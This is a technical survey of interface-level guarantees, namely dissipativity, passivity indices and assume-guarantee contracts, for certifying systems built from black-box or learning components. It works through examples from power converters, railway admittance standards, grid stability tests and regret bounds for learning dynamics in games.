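# Interface-level guarantees for systems built from heterogeneous learning components

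## What an interface-level guarantee is

An interface-level guarantee is a property of one part, or component, of a larger system, stated only in terms of that component's inputs and outputs. For example, a guarantee might be that the output is never more than twice as large as the input. Engineers use these guarantees to reason about systems when they did not build every component and cannot inspect every component. A component may be a power converter, a neural network that steers a vehicle or a software agent built on a language model. Its interface is the set of signals, messages or actions through which it and the rest of the system affect each other. A certificate is the proof or evidence that a component, or the whole system, has a stated property.

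*Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) describes car and aircraft companies that must integrate subsystems from suppliers with different design methods, software architectures and hardware. Much of the trouble appears during integration. In market research from 2008 that the paper reprints, 63% of the automotive industry's integration, testing and verification tasks ran late, compared with 30% of its architecture design and specification tasks.

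Learning makes the problem harder. One supplier may train a network on recorded data, another may train one by trial and error in a simulator, and a third may deliver a component that keeps adjusting itself in use. To certify the assembled system from its internals, an inspector needs every supplier's trained parameters, which suppliers have commercial reasons to keep secret, and a way to interpret them. Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Control-Oriented System Identification*, a survey of ways to learn models of physical systems, note that engineers cannot easily intuit how a black-box neural network will fail, so when a controller built on one performs poorly, its designer falls back on trial and error. Even if the inspector succeeds, the next update changes the parameters, and her certificate no longer describes the component. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1)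 Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, note that developers build safety-critical software in general faster than anyone can verify it across all its operating conditions.

The alternative is to certify each component at its interface and derive a property of the whole system from those certificates. That property then survives an update as long as the updated component still satisfies its guarantee. Deriving the property is difficult because components that work alone can still fail when combined.

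### Two amplifiers in a loop

Two amplifiers each multiply their input by a fixed factor, 2 for the first and 0.6 for the second, and output the result after a short delay. Tested separately, both behave well: a bounded input produces a bounded output, and when the input stops, the output stops after the delay.

Connecting the output of each amplifier to the input of the other makes a pulse grow with every trip around the loop, even though neither amplifier is faulty. A 1-volt pulse leaves the first amplifier at 2 volts and the second at 1.2 volts, so each trip multiplies it by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. After ten trips it would reach 6.2 volts, and after forty nearly 1,500, if nothing burnt out first.

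With a first amplifier whose factor is 1.5 instead, each trip multiplies the pulse by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so it falls to 0.35 volts after ten trips and 0.015 volts after forty. If noise adds at most 1 volt on every trip, the signal entering the first amplifier still never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 volts.

Only the two factors mattered. The arithmetic would be the same if one amplifier were a handful of transistors and the other a recently retrained neural network. Each factor is the component's gain, which is the largest factor by which it can amplify its input. Real components amplify some inputs more than others, so their gain describes the worst case. A product below 1 is therefore enough to make signals die out, but it is not always necessary. Gains of 2 and 0.6 have a product of 1.2, yet signals in the loop can still die out if the first component doubles only those signals that the second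 almost blocks. Interface-level guarantees are easy to combine, but many of them can rule out systems that would have worked.

### Dissipativity

Gain belongs to a wider family of guarantees that the control theorist Jan Willems introduced. His *Dissipative dynamical systems part I* (1972) and a companion paper from the same year brought together earlier results on electrical circuits, optimal control and the stability of connected systems (Hughes and Branford, 2021, *Dissipativity, reciprocity and passive network synthesis*).

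Write u for a component's input, y for its output and x for its internal state. The definition needs two functions. The storage function S(x), which is never negative, measures what the component has stored. The supply rate s(u, y) is the rate at which the interface can add to that store. A component is dissipative with respect to s if some storage function satisfies the following inequality for every starting state, every input and every interval from t₀ to t₁:

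S(x(t₁)) − S(x(t₀)) ≤ ∫ s(u(t), y(t)) dt, with the integral running from t₀ to t₁.

The component never stores more than its interface has supplied, and it dissipates the rest. In a later tutorial, *Dissipative Dynamical Systems*, Willems (2007) illustrates this with a small electrical circuit. The storage is the energy in the capacitor and the inductor, the supply rate is voltage times current at the terminals, and the resistors turn the rest of the supplied energy into heat. The stored quantity can also be something other than energy. For a vessel that exchanges heat with its surroundings, Willems derives a second inequality of the same form, in which the storage is the negative of the entropy.

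Two supply rates are used most often in practice, and *Dissipative Systems Theory* (van der Schaft, 2017) treats both as special cases of the same inequality. The first is the product of input and output, s = u·y. A component that is dissipative with respect to this supply rate is called passive. For an electrical component the product is power, so a passive component can never return more energy than it initially stored plus what it has since received.

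The second choice is s = ½γ²‖u‖² − ½‖y‖², where γ is a fixed number. Putting this into the inequality, and using the fact that storage is never negative, gives

∫ ‖y‖² dt ≤ γ² ∫ ‖u‖² dt + 2S(x(0)), with both integrals running from 0 to any later time.

The total squared output is at most γ² times the total squared input, plus an allowance for what the component held at the start. The gain is the smallest γ for which this holds. The delayed amplifier with a factor of 2 has a gain of exactly 2. Its storage function is half the squared output still in the delay, and the inequality holds with equality because the amplifier dissipates nothing in this sense.

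The definition mentions the internal state x, which an outsider cannot see, but van der Schaft proves a theorem that largely resolves this problem. A component is dissipative exactly when, from every starting state, the total supply that anyone can extract through its interface is finite. An outsider can therefore understand the guarantee without knowing the storage function, since it means that no input, however long or carefully chosen, can extract an unlimited supply from the component. Whoever proves the guarantee will usually still want a storage function, because the alternative is to consider every possible input. Hughes and Branford point out that the same external behaviour admits many internal descriptions, and that for a relaxed version of dissipativity, in which storage may go negative, whether a component qualifies can depend on the description chosen.

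### Contracts

Computer scientists arrived at a different family of guarantees, better suited to components that exchange messages or take discrete decisions. An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G). A is what the component may assume of its surroundings, and G is what it guarantees if the assumption holds. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, make this exact by treating everything as a set of runs, where a run is a complete history of what happened at the interface. A contains the runs in which the surroundings behave as assumed, and G those in which the guarantee holds. The component itself is the set M of runs that it can produce. It satisfies the contract when

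M ∩ A ⊆ G.

The guarantee holds in every run of the component where the assumption holds. If the assumption fails, the component may do anything without breaking the contract.

Narter and colleagues compare a contract to a datasheet. In their example of an automatic emergency brake, the vehicle component assumes, among other things, that it receives speed commands between 0 and 6 metres per second. It guarantees that its actual speed one step later is within half a metre per second of the command. If it received a command of 50, the guarantee would not apply, so somebody has to check that the safety supervisor, which issues the commands, keeps them within the range.

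The idea grew out of the logic of Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare, which describes a program by what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. That works for a program that runs alone from start to finish. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, extended it to networks of processes that communicate only through messages, with a pair of assertions for each process. Around the same time, Cliff Jones developed rely and guarantee conditions for programs that run side by side and can interfere with one another's variables. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, then gave a general rule for when the guarantees of components imply a guarantee for the whole system.

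They first wrote a specification as "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds". A component can satisfy this specification even if it breaks its guarantee first, as long as its environment breaks the assumption later. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) closed this gap by requiring the guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than the assumption. Many variants followed, and the 2018 monograph by Benveniste and co-authors gathers them into one general theory, in which a contract is a set of correct implementations together with a set of legal environments.

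An assumption in a contract does not constrain anybody, which matters a good deal for learned components. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a system that assumes its user never presses two keys at once but has no control over the user's fingers. To enforce the assumption, designers need another component, such as a runtime monitor, a program that watches an interface during operation and can block or replace an action.

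The other feature is substitution. Benveniste and colleagues show that a component that satisfies a contract also satisfies every contract that assumes more of the surroundings and guarantees less. A retrained network can therefore replace its predecessor without anyone rechecking the rest of the system, if somebody shows that the new network satisfies the old contract or a stronger one. Showing this is hard, but it involves only one component.

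### The three-step argument

Both families support the same form of argument:

1. Each component has an interface-level guarantee, backed by a certificate.
2. The system meets a composition condition, an extra check on how the components are connected.
3. From these two facts, a property of the whole system follows.

In the amplifier loop, step one consists of the gains 1.5 and 0.6, step two is the check that their product is below 1, and the system property is that signals die out.

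Abadi and Lamport's rule for contracts has three requirements. The first, which is step one, is that every component satisfies its own contract. The other two make up the composition condition. The component guarantees must together imply the guarantee wanted for the system, and each component's assumption must follow from the system's assumption plus the other components' guarantees. Because each component may rely on the others, the reasoning can be circular, and it is then valid only under further restrictions.

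Meissen, Lessard and colleagues (2014), in *Compositional Performance Certification of Interconnected Systems using ADMM*, give a general form of the condition for dissipative components. The analyst picks a supply rate for the whole system that expresses the desired performance. For every combination of signals the wiring allows, the components' supply rates must add up to no more than the system's supply rate. Adding the components' inequalities then gives the inequality for the whole system, with the sum of their storage functions as its storage function. Passive components joined in suitable ways meet the condition automatically, which partly explains why engineers like passivity.

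Meissen and colleagues need each component's equations to prove its guarantee, but only the supply rates and the wiring to check the composition condition. Their algorithm therefore splits the work. A central calculation proposes a supply rate for each component, and a separate calculation for each component finds the nearest supply rate that provably holds. The two alternate until the composition condition is met. The same division suits a supply chain, where the maker of a component, who can look inside it, proves its guarantee, and the company that assembles the system checks the composition condition without looking inside any component.

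With a learned component, most of the difficulty is in step one, because the maker can inspect the network and still not understand it. The certificate might be a mathematical proof, a design that makes a violation impossible, a monitor that blocks violations as they arise, or a record of tests. These vary widely in strength. The derivation in step three adds no evidence, so a system property that rests on four proved guarantees and one lightly tested one is no better supported than the lightly tested one.

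### Safety and stability

The argument usually concludes with one of two kinds of system property, which are easy to confuse.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Under Abadi and Lamport's test, such a property can become false only through a violation at some definite instant. "The car never comes within a metre of the obstacle" is a safety property, because a recording of any violation shows the moment when it occurred. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is a different kind of requirement, called a liveness property, because at no point in an unfinished journey has the car definitely failed to arrive. A useful specification generally needs some liveness properties, because a system that does nothing, such as a car that never moves, satisfies every safety property. The supervisor in the emergency-braking example must therefore keep returning to its moving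 mode, provided the road keeps clearing.

A system is stable if disturbances stay bounded or die out. In the standard definition, which Sivaranjani and colleagues restate, a resting state is stable if the system stays as close to it as desired whenever it starts close enough. The state is asymptotically stable if the system also eventually returns to it. Dissipativity leads naturally to the first kind of stability. If the supply at the interface is cut off, the storage cannot rise, which makes it what control theorists call a Lyapunov function. According to Hughes and Branford, Willems's 1972 paper proved that a state of minimum storage is stable if the storage function is continuous and has a sharp enough minimum there. The theorem does not guarantee that the system returns to that state, which requires something in the system to keep dissipating.

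Neither stability nor safety implies the other. A power network can be stable at a voltage that ruins the equipment plugged into it, and the amplifier loop with a product of 0.9 settles at silence even if its owner wants sound. Conversely, a car that weaves forever without leaving its lane still meets the requirement to stay in the lane. A stability proof can yield a safety property if it gives a numerical bound. For example, the 10-volt bound in the amplifier loop is useful if the equipment tolerates 10 volts.

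### Four things that may be unknown

Calling a learned component a "black box" does not specify what is hidden. At least four things could be. The weights are the numbers that training sets. The architecture is the arrangement of computations that use those numbers, such as how many layers a network has and how they connect. The learning rule is the procedure that changes the weights in response to data, and it may still be running. The goal is what the component's behaviour tends to bring about, which may differ from what its maker intended.

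Components vary greatly in how many of these an outsider knows. The buyer of a conventional power converter may lack the circuit diagram but can be confident that nothing inside it learns. A research team that trains its own neural controller knows the weights, the architecture and the learning rule, and has at least written down the objective. A company that rents a language model over the internet may know none of the four.

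Not knowing a component's weights or architecture mostly affects how a guarantee can be established. Without the weights, nobody outside can calculate a network's gain, so the buyer must measure it or trust the supplier. Without the architecture, nobody outside can use proof methods that rely on a particular structure. An unknown learning rule affects how long the guarantee lasts. In the amplifier loop, the first gain must stay below 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If the first component is a network whose gain was 1.5 when certified and learning raises it to 1.8, the product of the gains becomes 1.08 and signals grow, even though the certificate was correct when issued. To prevent this, either the learning rule must keep the gain below the bound at every update, or something outside the network must enforce the bound.

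A gain bound covers the worst that a component can do within it, so a component with a gain of 1.5 cannot make the loop diverge, whatever its goal. To that extent an interface-level guarantee makes the goal irrelevant, which is much of its appeal for systems that nobody can fully inspect. But the guarantee covers only the property that somebody thought to derive, and the component's goal still determines which of the permitted outputs occur. For example, a brake that always stops the car at the last permitted moment satisfies the same contract as one that stops it gently.

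## Power converters: passivity as a condition for connecting to a network

A power converter changes electricity from one form to another by switching it on and off rapidly. Solar parks, batteries, data centres and modern electric locomotives connect to their supply through converters. When the supply voltage fluctuates, the converter's control software largely determines how its current responds, and manufacturers treat that software as a trade secret.

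Railways and grid operators accept these devices anyway, provided that each has a property engineers can measure at its terminals. The property is usually passivity, which means that the device cannot act as a net source of energy. Power converters are an easier case than neural networks, but written rules and test procedures already exist for certifying them without examining their internals.

### Adding two storage functions

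Suppose two passive components form a loop. The output of the first is the input of the second, and the output of the second, with its sign reversed, is the input of the first, so u₂ = y₁ and u₁ = −y₂. The reversed sign is natural in a circuit, where the power that one device receives is the power that the other gives up. Each component has a storage function, and passivity limits how fast it can grow:

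dS₁/dt ≤ u₁y₁ and dS₂/dt ≤ u₂y₂.

Adding the two inequalities and inserting the wiring gives

d(S₁ + S₂)/dt ≤ u₁y₁ + u₂y₂ = −y₂y₁ + y₁y₂ = 0.

The total storage cannot rise, so a resting state of minimum storage is stable. This is the passivity theorem in its simplest form. *Decentralized Stability Certificates for Interoperability in Power-Electronics-Dominated Power Systems* (Huang, Häberle and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for linear components in which disturbances also die out. This version requires one component to be passive and the other to be strictly passive, meaning that it always dissipates something.

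This calculation does not use the components' gains. Two passive components can each amplify a signal a thousandfold and still be stable when connected, even though they would fail the gain test from the amplifier loop.

### Surplus and shortage

Many real devices are not quite passive, while others dissipate more than passivity demands. Engineers express the difference with two numbers, called passivity indices, in a modified supply rate:

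s = u·y − v u² − r y².

The input index v compares the surplus or shortage of dissipation with the size of the input, and the output index r does the same for the output. A positive index means that the component dissipates at least that much, and a negative index means that it may release energy it never received. Repeating the addition for the same loop, with u₁² = y₂² and u₂² = y₁², gives

d(S₁ + S₂)/dt ≤ −(v₁ + r₂) y₂² − (v₂ + r₁) y₁².

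The loop is stable if v₁ + r₂ and v₂ + r₁ are both positive. Each sum pairs one component's input index with the other's output index, because those two indices describe the same signal.

Let r₁ = −0.3, v₂ = 0.5, v₁ = 0.1 and r₂ = 0. The first component may release energy at a rate of up to 0.3y₁² beyond what it receives. The second component takes y₁ as its input and dissipates at least 0.5y₁², which offsets this excess and leaves a net dissipation of at least 0.2y₁². Since v₁ + r₂ = 0.1, the total storage falls at a rate of at least 0.2y₁² + 0.1y₂². If v₂ were only 0.2, v₂ + r₁ would be −0.1 and the proof would fail, though the loop might still be stable.

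### Any number of components

For N components the same bookkeeping fits into one matrix inequality. Meissen and colleagues write the supply rate of component i as a quadratic expression in its input and output, with a symmetric matrix Xᵢ of coefficients. For the passivity indices, Xᵢ has −vᵢ and −rᵢ on its diagonal and ½ in the other two places. A matrix M describes the wiring. From the components' outputs and any outside disturbance, it gives the components' inputs and whatever system output the analyst cares about. A further matrix W holds the supply rate that the analyst wants for the whole system. The composition condition is

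[M; I]ᵀ Pᵀ diag(X₁, …, X_N, −W) P [M; I] ⪯ 0,

where [M; I] is M stacked on an identity matrix, P merely puts the signals in the right order, and ⪯ 0 means that the quadratic expression is never positive. Multiplying both sides by the vector of outputs and disturbances gives back the earlier condition on the sum of the supply rates.

With passivity indices and no outside signals, the condition shortens to

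½(M + Mᵀ) − MᵀVM − R ⪯ 0,

where V and R are diagonal matrices of the input and output indices. In the two-component loop the first term vanishes, and the rest is a diagonal matrix with entries −(v₂ + r₁) = −0.2 and −(v₁ + r₂) = −0.1.

Meissen and colleagues also show that for linear components, under a mild assumption about the wiring, suitable supply rates exist whenever the whole system has a quadratic storage function that splits into one term per component. For such components, the method therefore misses only systems whose stability proof needs terms that mix the states of different components. They also extend the condition to components that are dissipative around every possible resting state, so nobody has to calculate beforehand where the assembled system will settle. This is useful for a grid because its resting state changes with demand.

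### Locomotives

Older electric locomotives regulated their motors with stepped transformers and resistances, and behaved passively at every frequency. In the early 1990s manufacturers began to use switching converters, which can feed energy back into the overhead line at frequencies other than the supply frequency. *Resonance stability in Electrical Railway Systems* (Pendharkar, 2013) attributes instabilities in Switzerland in the 1990s to a failure to account for this exchange of energy between vehicles and substations. Pendharkar, then an engineer at the train manufacturer Bombardier, notes that the instabilities coincided with the arrival of the new drives. He cites a 1995 report in a Swiss railway journal on "mysterious" locomotive faults around Zurich.

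Railway engineers responded with a rule of thumb called the input-admittance criterion. A device's input admittance is the current it draws per volt applied at a given frequency, expressed as a complex number because the current can lead or lag the voltage. The device absorbs energy at frequencies where the real part is positive and is active, meaning it gives energy back, where the real part is negative. The criterion forbids resonances in the supply network at frequencies where a vehicle is active. The manufacturer is responsible for the vehicle's admittance, and the railway is responsible for the resonances.

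*Fixed installations and rolling stock for railway applications* (CENELEC, 2025), the second part of the European standard EN 50388, turned this division into precise requirements for alternating-current railways. National standards bodies had until the end of March 2026 to adopt it. The standard defines a limit frequency. The lowest resonance of the power supply must lie above that limit, and every controlled element, such as a locomotive, must be passive at all frequencies above it. In most cases the manufacturer has to measure the frequency response of the input admittance, but in certain cases a simulation or a declaration of conformity is enough. The requirements do not apply to rolling stock or supply equipment already in service.

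In *Design for Passivity in the Z-Domain for LCL Grid-Connected Converters*, Freijedo, Dujic and Marrero-Sosa measure admittance with a frequency sweep, following an earlier edition's procedure in simulation. They add a voltage ripple at one frequency to the supply, wait for the currents to settle and extract the part of the current at that frequency. Dividing this by the ripple gives the size and phase of the admittance at that frequency. The converter is passive there if the phase lies between −90 and 90 degrees. They then repeat the test at the next frequency. The procedure requires access to the converter's terminals but not to its control software.

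For years the criterion had no proof. Pendharkar provides one by letting the vehicle's admittance Y have a negative real part, as long as

Re[Y(iω) + k/(iω + a)] > 0 at every frequency ω,

for two positive numbers k and a that an engineer can choose from the measurements. The added term is the admittance of a resistor and an inductor in series, so the vehicle would be passive if somebody connected that small circuit across its terminals. The real part of the term is ka/(ω² + a²), which shrinks as the frequency rises. The vehicle may therefore be active at low frequencies but must be practically passive at high ones.

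Since the extra circuit does not exist, the network has to supply the missing dissipation. If Z is the network's impedance, the inverse of its admittance, the requirement becomes

|Z(iω)|² < ((a² + ω²)/ka) · Re Z(iω).

A resonance is a peak in the size of Z. This inequality limits the peak at each frequency and allows higher peaks at higher frequencies, whereas the original criterion did not state how large a peak was acceptable. The argument is the same as with the passivity indices, except that the shortage now varies with frequency. For n identical vehicles, k becomes nk and the factor in front of Re Z is divided by n. The vehicles' positions on the line do not matter, because the cables between them are passive.

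Pendharkar tested the result on a metro whose lowest network resonance was near 400 Hz. With k = 0.3 and a = 2π·100, chosen from measured admittances, he could certify 150 vehicles running at once. He then considered vehicles that inject current to cancel the 150 Hz currents produced by older trains. This makes the vehicles active around 150 Hz and raises k to 1.8 and a to 2π·170. Each vehicle's permitted shortage at 400 Hz is then about nine times as large, so the certificate covers only about 25 vehicles, although the calculation does not show that adding more would cause instability.

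The standard's passivity requirement does not cover the lowest frequencies either. For these, CENELEC asks for a demonstration of stable operation in predefined scenarios, with one or several identical vehicles at one location. This is usually done by simulation over time, so this part of the approval depends on a model of the combined system.

### Electricity grids

Grid operators have the same problem on a larger scale. According to Huang and colleagues, wind and solar generated 30% of the European Union's electricity in 2025, ahead of fossil fuels for the first time. This power reaches the grid through converters, and interactions between converters and the network have often caused oscillations in wind farms and even data centres. After an oscillation, operators spend considerable effort adjusting detailed simulation models until they reproduce it, but they still largely cannot predict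 the next one.

A complete model of the grid would help, but operators cannot build one because vendors and operators hold their data separately and converters' inner control loops differ between manufacturers. Even if every vendor cooperated, the usual stability calculations would be unmanageable for a large grid because it has so many converters, each with many internal variables.

Several bodies have therefore started to specify behaviour at the terminals. Huang and colleagues report these requirements for grid-forming converters, which set the local voltage and frequency themselves instead of following those of the grid:

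| Body | Frequencies | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| NERC, the reliability organisation for North America | 0–300 Hz | Non-negative resistance and passive behaviour |
| UNIFI, a US consortium for grid-forming technology | About 4–40 Hz | Passive behaviour, with low gain from 10 to 40 Hz |
| Fingrid, the Finnish grid operator | 0–47 Hz and 53–250 Hz | Positive resistance |

Engineers use "positive resistance" to mean an impedance with a positive real part. The gap in Fingrid's range surrounds 50 Hz, the frequency of the European grid. Huang and colleagues cite work showing that a generic grid-forming converter is not passive near the grid frequency. The simple passivity theorem assumes passivity at every frequency, and none of these ranges covers every frequency. Compliance therefore establishes only part of what the theorem requires, and another argument has to cover the remaining frequencies.

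### Why full passivity is hard to reach

Delay makes passivity difficult to achieve at high frequencies. A digital controller samples the voltage, calculates a response and applies it a moment later. Suppose a controller imitates a resistor but responds one sampling period late. The delay shifts the phase of the response more as the frequency rises, and the shift reaches 90 degrees at a quarter of the sampling frequency. Beyond that point, the converter feeds energy back into the network. In Freijedo and colleagues' example, the controller samples 5,000 times a second, so the shift reaches 90 degrees at 1,250 Hz. Freijedo and colleagues treat a quarter of the sampling frequency as a reasonable upper limit for shaping the converter's admittance. At higher frequencies, they rely on a capacitor in the output filter to keep disturbances away from the controller.

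A different obstacle arises at low frequencies. A grid-following converter tracks the phase of the grid voltage, so when that phase drifts slowly, the converter's exported current drifts with it and reinforces the disturbance. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) calculate the effect for a common design in *Limitations of Using Passivity Index to Analyze Grid–Inverter Interactions*. Near zero frequency, with the voltage controller off and no reactive power (power that flows back and forth without doing useful work), their formula for the input index reduces to minus the exported current divided by the voltage. In units of the converter's rating, the index is 0 when the converter exports nothing and −1 at full power, whatever the control settings.

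The network could in principle cover a converter's shortage of passivity, but only through resistance in its lines, because inductors and capacitors have a passivity index of zero. Operators seldom know that resistance exactly, and adding more would waste power.

A converter's lack of passivity is also a poor guide to instability. Chen and colleagues compare two designs that differ only in one voltage-control setting. The design that is non-passive over the wider range of frequencies is stable, and the other is unstable. They found something similar in the laboratory with a converter on a weak grid, one that barely absorbs the converter's rated power. Raising a damping setting from 5 to 5.5 narrowed the calculated non-passive range but set off a slow oscillation. They repeated all their experiments three times on different dates. They advise against using passivity to analyse grid–inverter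 interactions at low frequencies.

Their results are consistent with the theorem, which applies only to devices that meet its conditions. But they undermine the common practice of making a converter "more passive" in the hope of improving grid stability.

The certificate itself can also be wrong. Engineers usually calculate the indices from the frequency response without constructing a storage function. The formula for the output index uses the inverse of the response and is valid only if that inverse is also stable. The admittance of a grid-connected converter often fails this requirement. In one of Chen and colleagues' numerical examples, raising the exported power from 0.8 to 1.0 of the rating made the sum of the indices positive at every frequency, which appeared to prove stability, but the system was unstable. They recommend using the input index for the converter's admittance, because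 that formula requires only the admittance itself to be stable.

### Tests that demand less

Full passivity is stricter than stability requires. In a loop of two linear components with one signal each, an oscillation can sustain itself only if the signal returns in phase and at least as large as it started. Because the loop reverses the signal's sign, this happens when the components' gains multiply to 1 or more and their phase shifts add up to 180 degrees. Ruling out one of these conditions at each frequency is therefore enough for stability.

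The small-phase theorem guarantees stability if the phases of the converter and the network add up to less than 180 degrees in either direction. Passivity is the special case in which each phase stays between −90 and 90 degrees. A converter with a phase of 120 degrees is not passive, but it meets the small-phase condition if the network's phase is between −60 and 60 degrees. Real converters have several linked signals, so the theorem uses a range of phases for each converter.

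This flexibility makes connection rules harder to write. When many converters share a network, the decentralised version also requires all their phases to fit within a window of less than 180 degrees, so whether one vendor's device is acceptable can depend on another's. Passivity avoids this by fixing the window for all devices in advance.

A mixed gain-phase test lets the engineer use the gain condition at some frequencies and the phase condition at others. Huang and colleagues also use the Davis–Wielandt shell, a three-dimensional shape that records gain and phase together at each frequency. If the converter's shape and the network's shapes do not intersect at any frequency, the loop is stable. Comparing two-dimensional projections of the shapes instead takes less computation. Huang and colleagues rank the full shell as rejecting the fewest stable systems but taking the most computation,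 and passivity and gain as the easiest to interpret. They suggest starting with the simple tests and using the shapes only at frequencies where those tests fail.

They test this on two simulated grids. The first has nine buses, the junctions of a network, and three grid-following converters. All three converters pass the gain test below 15 Hz and the phase test above 53 Hz. Between those frequencies, neither test is conclusive. A two-dimensional comparison in that range passes the first two converters but not the third, whose phase tracking is much faster. The simulation shows sustained oscillations. After they slow the third converter's tracking from 96.2 to 20 radians per second, it passes, and the oscillations die out. The test thus showed which converter to change, and its owner could change it without altering the others.

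The second grid has 68 buses, four grid-forming converters and eleven grid-following ones. It could be certified with the gain test below 12.5 Hz, the phase test above 15 Hz and the two-dimensional comparison in between. In simulation, all 15 converters recovered from a brief voltage dip. However, the certification counted the grid-forming converters as part of the network, because testing each converter separately would have missed their stabilising effect on the others. The operator therefore needs to know how those four behave before it can assess the remaining eleven. Huang and colleagues partly address this by using only the passivity indices of the grid-forming converters to calculate a lower bound on how much they strengthen the network.

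Häberle, He and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Parametric Stability Certificates for Grid-Forming Converter Control*, also rely on passivity, but use the converters' surplus to make up for what the network lacks. The network is not passive when the grid is described in terms of power, frequency and voltage. They therefore add a term to the network's equations that makes it passive, and a matching feedback term to the converters' equations, which leaves the loop's behaviour and the hardware unchanged. The converters must remain passive after this adjustment, which gives each owner an explicit limit on the control settings. The limit depends on the owner's converter and a few facts about the network, but not on the settings of other converters. According to Huang and colleagues, the resulting conditions suggest that grids with many devices joined by short lines could have stability problems.

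Huang and colleagues' two case studies show that the weaker tests can certify realistic simulated systems, but two grids are too few to tell how often a harmless converter would fail the tests.

### What the certificate covers

Most of these certificates describe small disturbances around one operating point, so a sweep at one power level does not establish the index at another. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, for example, the same converter with the same software has an index of 0 when idle and −1 at full power.

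*Decentralized Stability Certificates in IBR-Dominated Grids* (Wang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how strongly a converter may adjust its voltage in response to reactive power. The limit tightens as the lines carry more load, which increases the angle between the voltages at their ends. If those voltages are equal in size and every line at a converter has the same angle θ, the limit is proportional to 1/(1/cos θ − 1), so increasing θ from 10 to 30 degrees cuts it to about a tenth. The paper warns that certificates derived for a lightly loaded grid can be too optimistic for a stressed one.

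A simplified model of the lines causes a similar error. Huang and colleagues simulated three grid-forming converters and varied the settings of one. The system stayed stable when that converter met the conditions derived from a model with fast line dynamics, but became unstable when it met only the looser conditions from a model without them. Operators don't need to inspect the converter's software, but they still need a good model of their own network.

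The test also assumes fixed software. Any change to the control settings requires a new sweep, and a controller that keeps adjusting itself would need a guarantee that holds throughout learning. Even for fixed software, the sweep covers only the frequencies and operating points the tester chose.

The certificate guarantees only stability. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a newer type of grid-forming control for which they can prove passivity properties of the full nonlinear equations. The converters have negative passivity indices, which the network's surplus offsets if one control angle matches the electrical properties of the lines. When the simulated grid voltage suddenly falls to half its normal value, converters with the matching angle meet the condition and settle at a new operating point after a large surge of current. If the angle is zero, the condition fails and the system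 loses stability. The first outcome satisfies the guarantee even though the grid voltage is still at half its normal value.

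## Players who learn in a game: a guarantee for a class of learning rules

An admittance sweep cannot certify a component that is still learning. Control engineers have proved guarantees that hold throughout learning for players who repeatedly choose from a fixed list of actions and adjust their choices to the payoffs. Each guarantee covers a class of learning rules, so an outsider can use it without knowing which rule in the class a player follows.

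### The loop between learner and game

In a large population of drivers, each driver chooses one of n routes. The strategy x lists the share of drivers on each route, so its entries add up to 1. The payoff vector p lists each route's current payoff, such as the negative of its travel time. The game is the function F that turns strategies into payoffs, p = F(x). The learning rule turns the stream of payoffs into a stream of strategies, so the game and the learning rule form a feedback loop, as a converter and its network do. The same equations describe a single player who picks actions at random, with xᵢ as the probability of action i.

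At a Nash equilibrium nobody can gain by switching alone. Every action in use pays the same, and no unused action pays more.

The best-known learning rule is replicator dynamics:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (pᵢ − p·x).

An action's share grows when its payoff is above the current average, p·x, and shrinks when its payoff is below it. A player can produce the same behaviour by keeping a running total of each action's payoffs and choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its total. This is the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, a standard online learning algorithm.

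### From storage to regret

Regret is the difference between what a fixed strategy x̄ would have earned and what the learner did earn, given the payoffs that actually occurred:

R_T(x̄) = ∫ p·(x̄ − x) dt, with the integral running from 0 to T.

A rule has finite regret if one constant bounds this quantity for every payoff stream, every x̄ and every T. Abdelraouf, Piliouras and Shamma (2025), in *Passivity, No-Regret, and Convergent Learning in Contractive Games*, build on an earlier result that derives finite regret from passivity. Treat p as the learner's input and x − x̄ as its output. If the learner is passive for this pair, it has a storage function V, never negative, with

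V(T) − V(0) ≤ ∫ p·(x − x̄) dt = −R_T(x̄).

Rearranging gives R_T(x̄) ≤ V(0) − V(T) ≤ V(0), so regret never exceeds the initial storage.

For replicator dynamics, the storage function is Σ x̄ᵢ ln(x̄ᵢ/xᵢ), a standard measure of how far x is from x̄. It changes at the rate −Σ x̄ᵢ(pᵢ − p·x) = p·(x − x̄), which equals the supply, so the rule dissipates nothing. If x̄ puts all probability on action i, the storage is −ln xᵢ. A learner that starts with equal probabilities on three actions therefore has a regret of at most ln 3, about 1.10, however long it plays and whatever the payoffs are. Its regret approaches this bound if one action's payoff is always 1 and the others' are always 0. With 1,000 actions, the bound is only 6.9. But if an action starts with probability zero, the bound for that action is infinite, and replicator dynamics never plays it.

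A constant bound on regret depends on continuous time. Algorithms that update in rounds can keep regret over T rounds to the order of √T, so the average regret per round still goes to zero as T grows.

Many reasonable rules lack finite regret. Abdelraouf and colleagues tested several on two actions, one paying sin t and the other always paying 0.5. Players averaged 0.453 under Smith dynamics, in which they switch from worse to better actions at a rate proportional to the payoff difference, and 0.374 under Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamics, in which they switch only to actions that pay more than the average. Always choosing the second action would have averaged 0.5. One such payoff stream is enough to refute finite regret, but the certificate has to come from a mathematical proof about the rule, because no number of favourable streams can prove it.

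### What a bound on regret leaves open

Finite regret is a guarantee relative to fixed strategies, which can be a low standard. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (Abdelraouf and Shamma, 2026) considers two actions with payoffs sin t and −sin t. Always playing the same action gives an average payoff of zero, and so does replicator dynamics. Smith dynamics averages 0.33 and BNN dynamics 0.18, although neither has finite regret.

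The reason is that replicator dynamics acts on the running total of payoffs, which lags sinusoidal payoffs by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. For rules that pass the payoffs through a linear filter and then choose by exponential weights, Abdelraouf and Shamma show that the average reward from sinusoidal payoffs is proportional to the cosine of the lag, which is zero at 90 degrees. They also prove that a version of replicator dynamics that extrapolates from recent payoffs earns at least as much in total as the standard version on every payoff stream.

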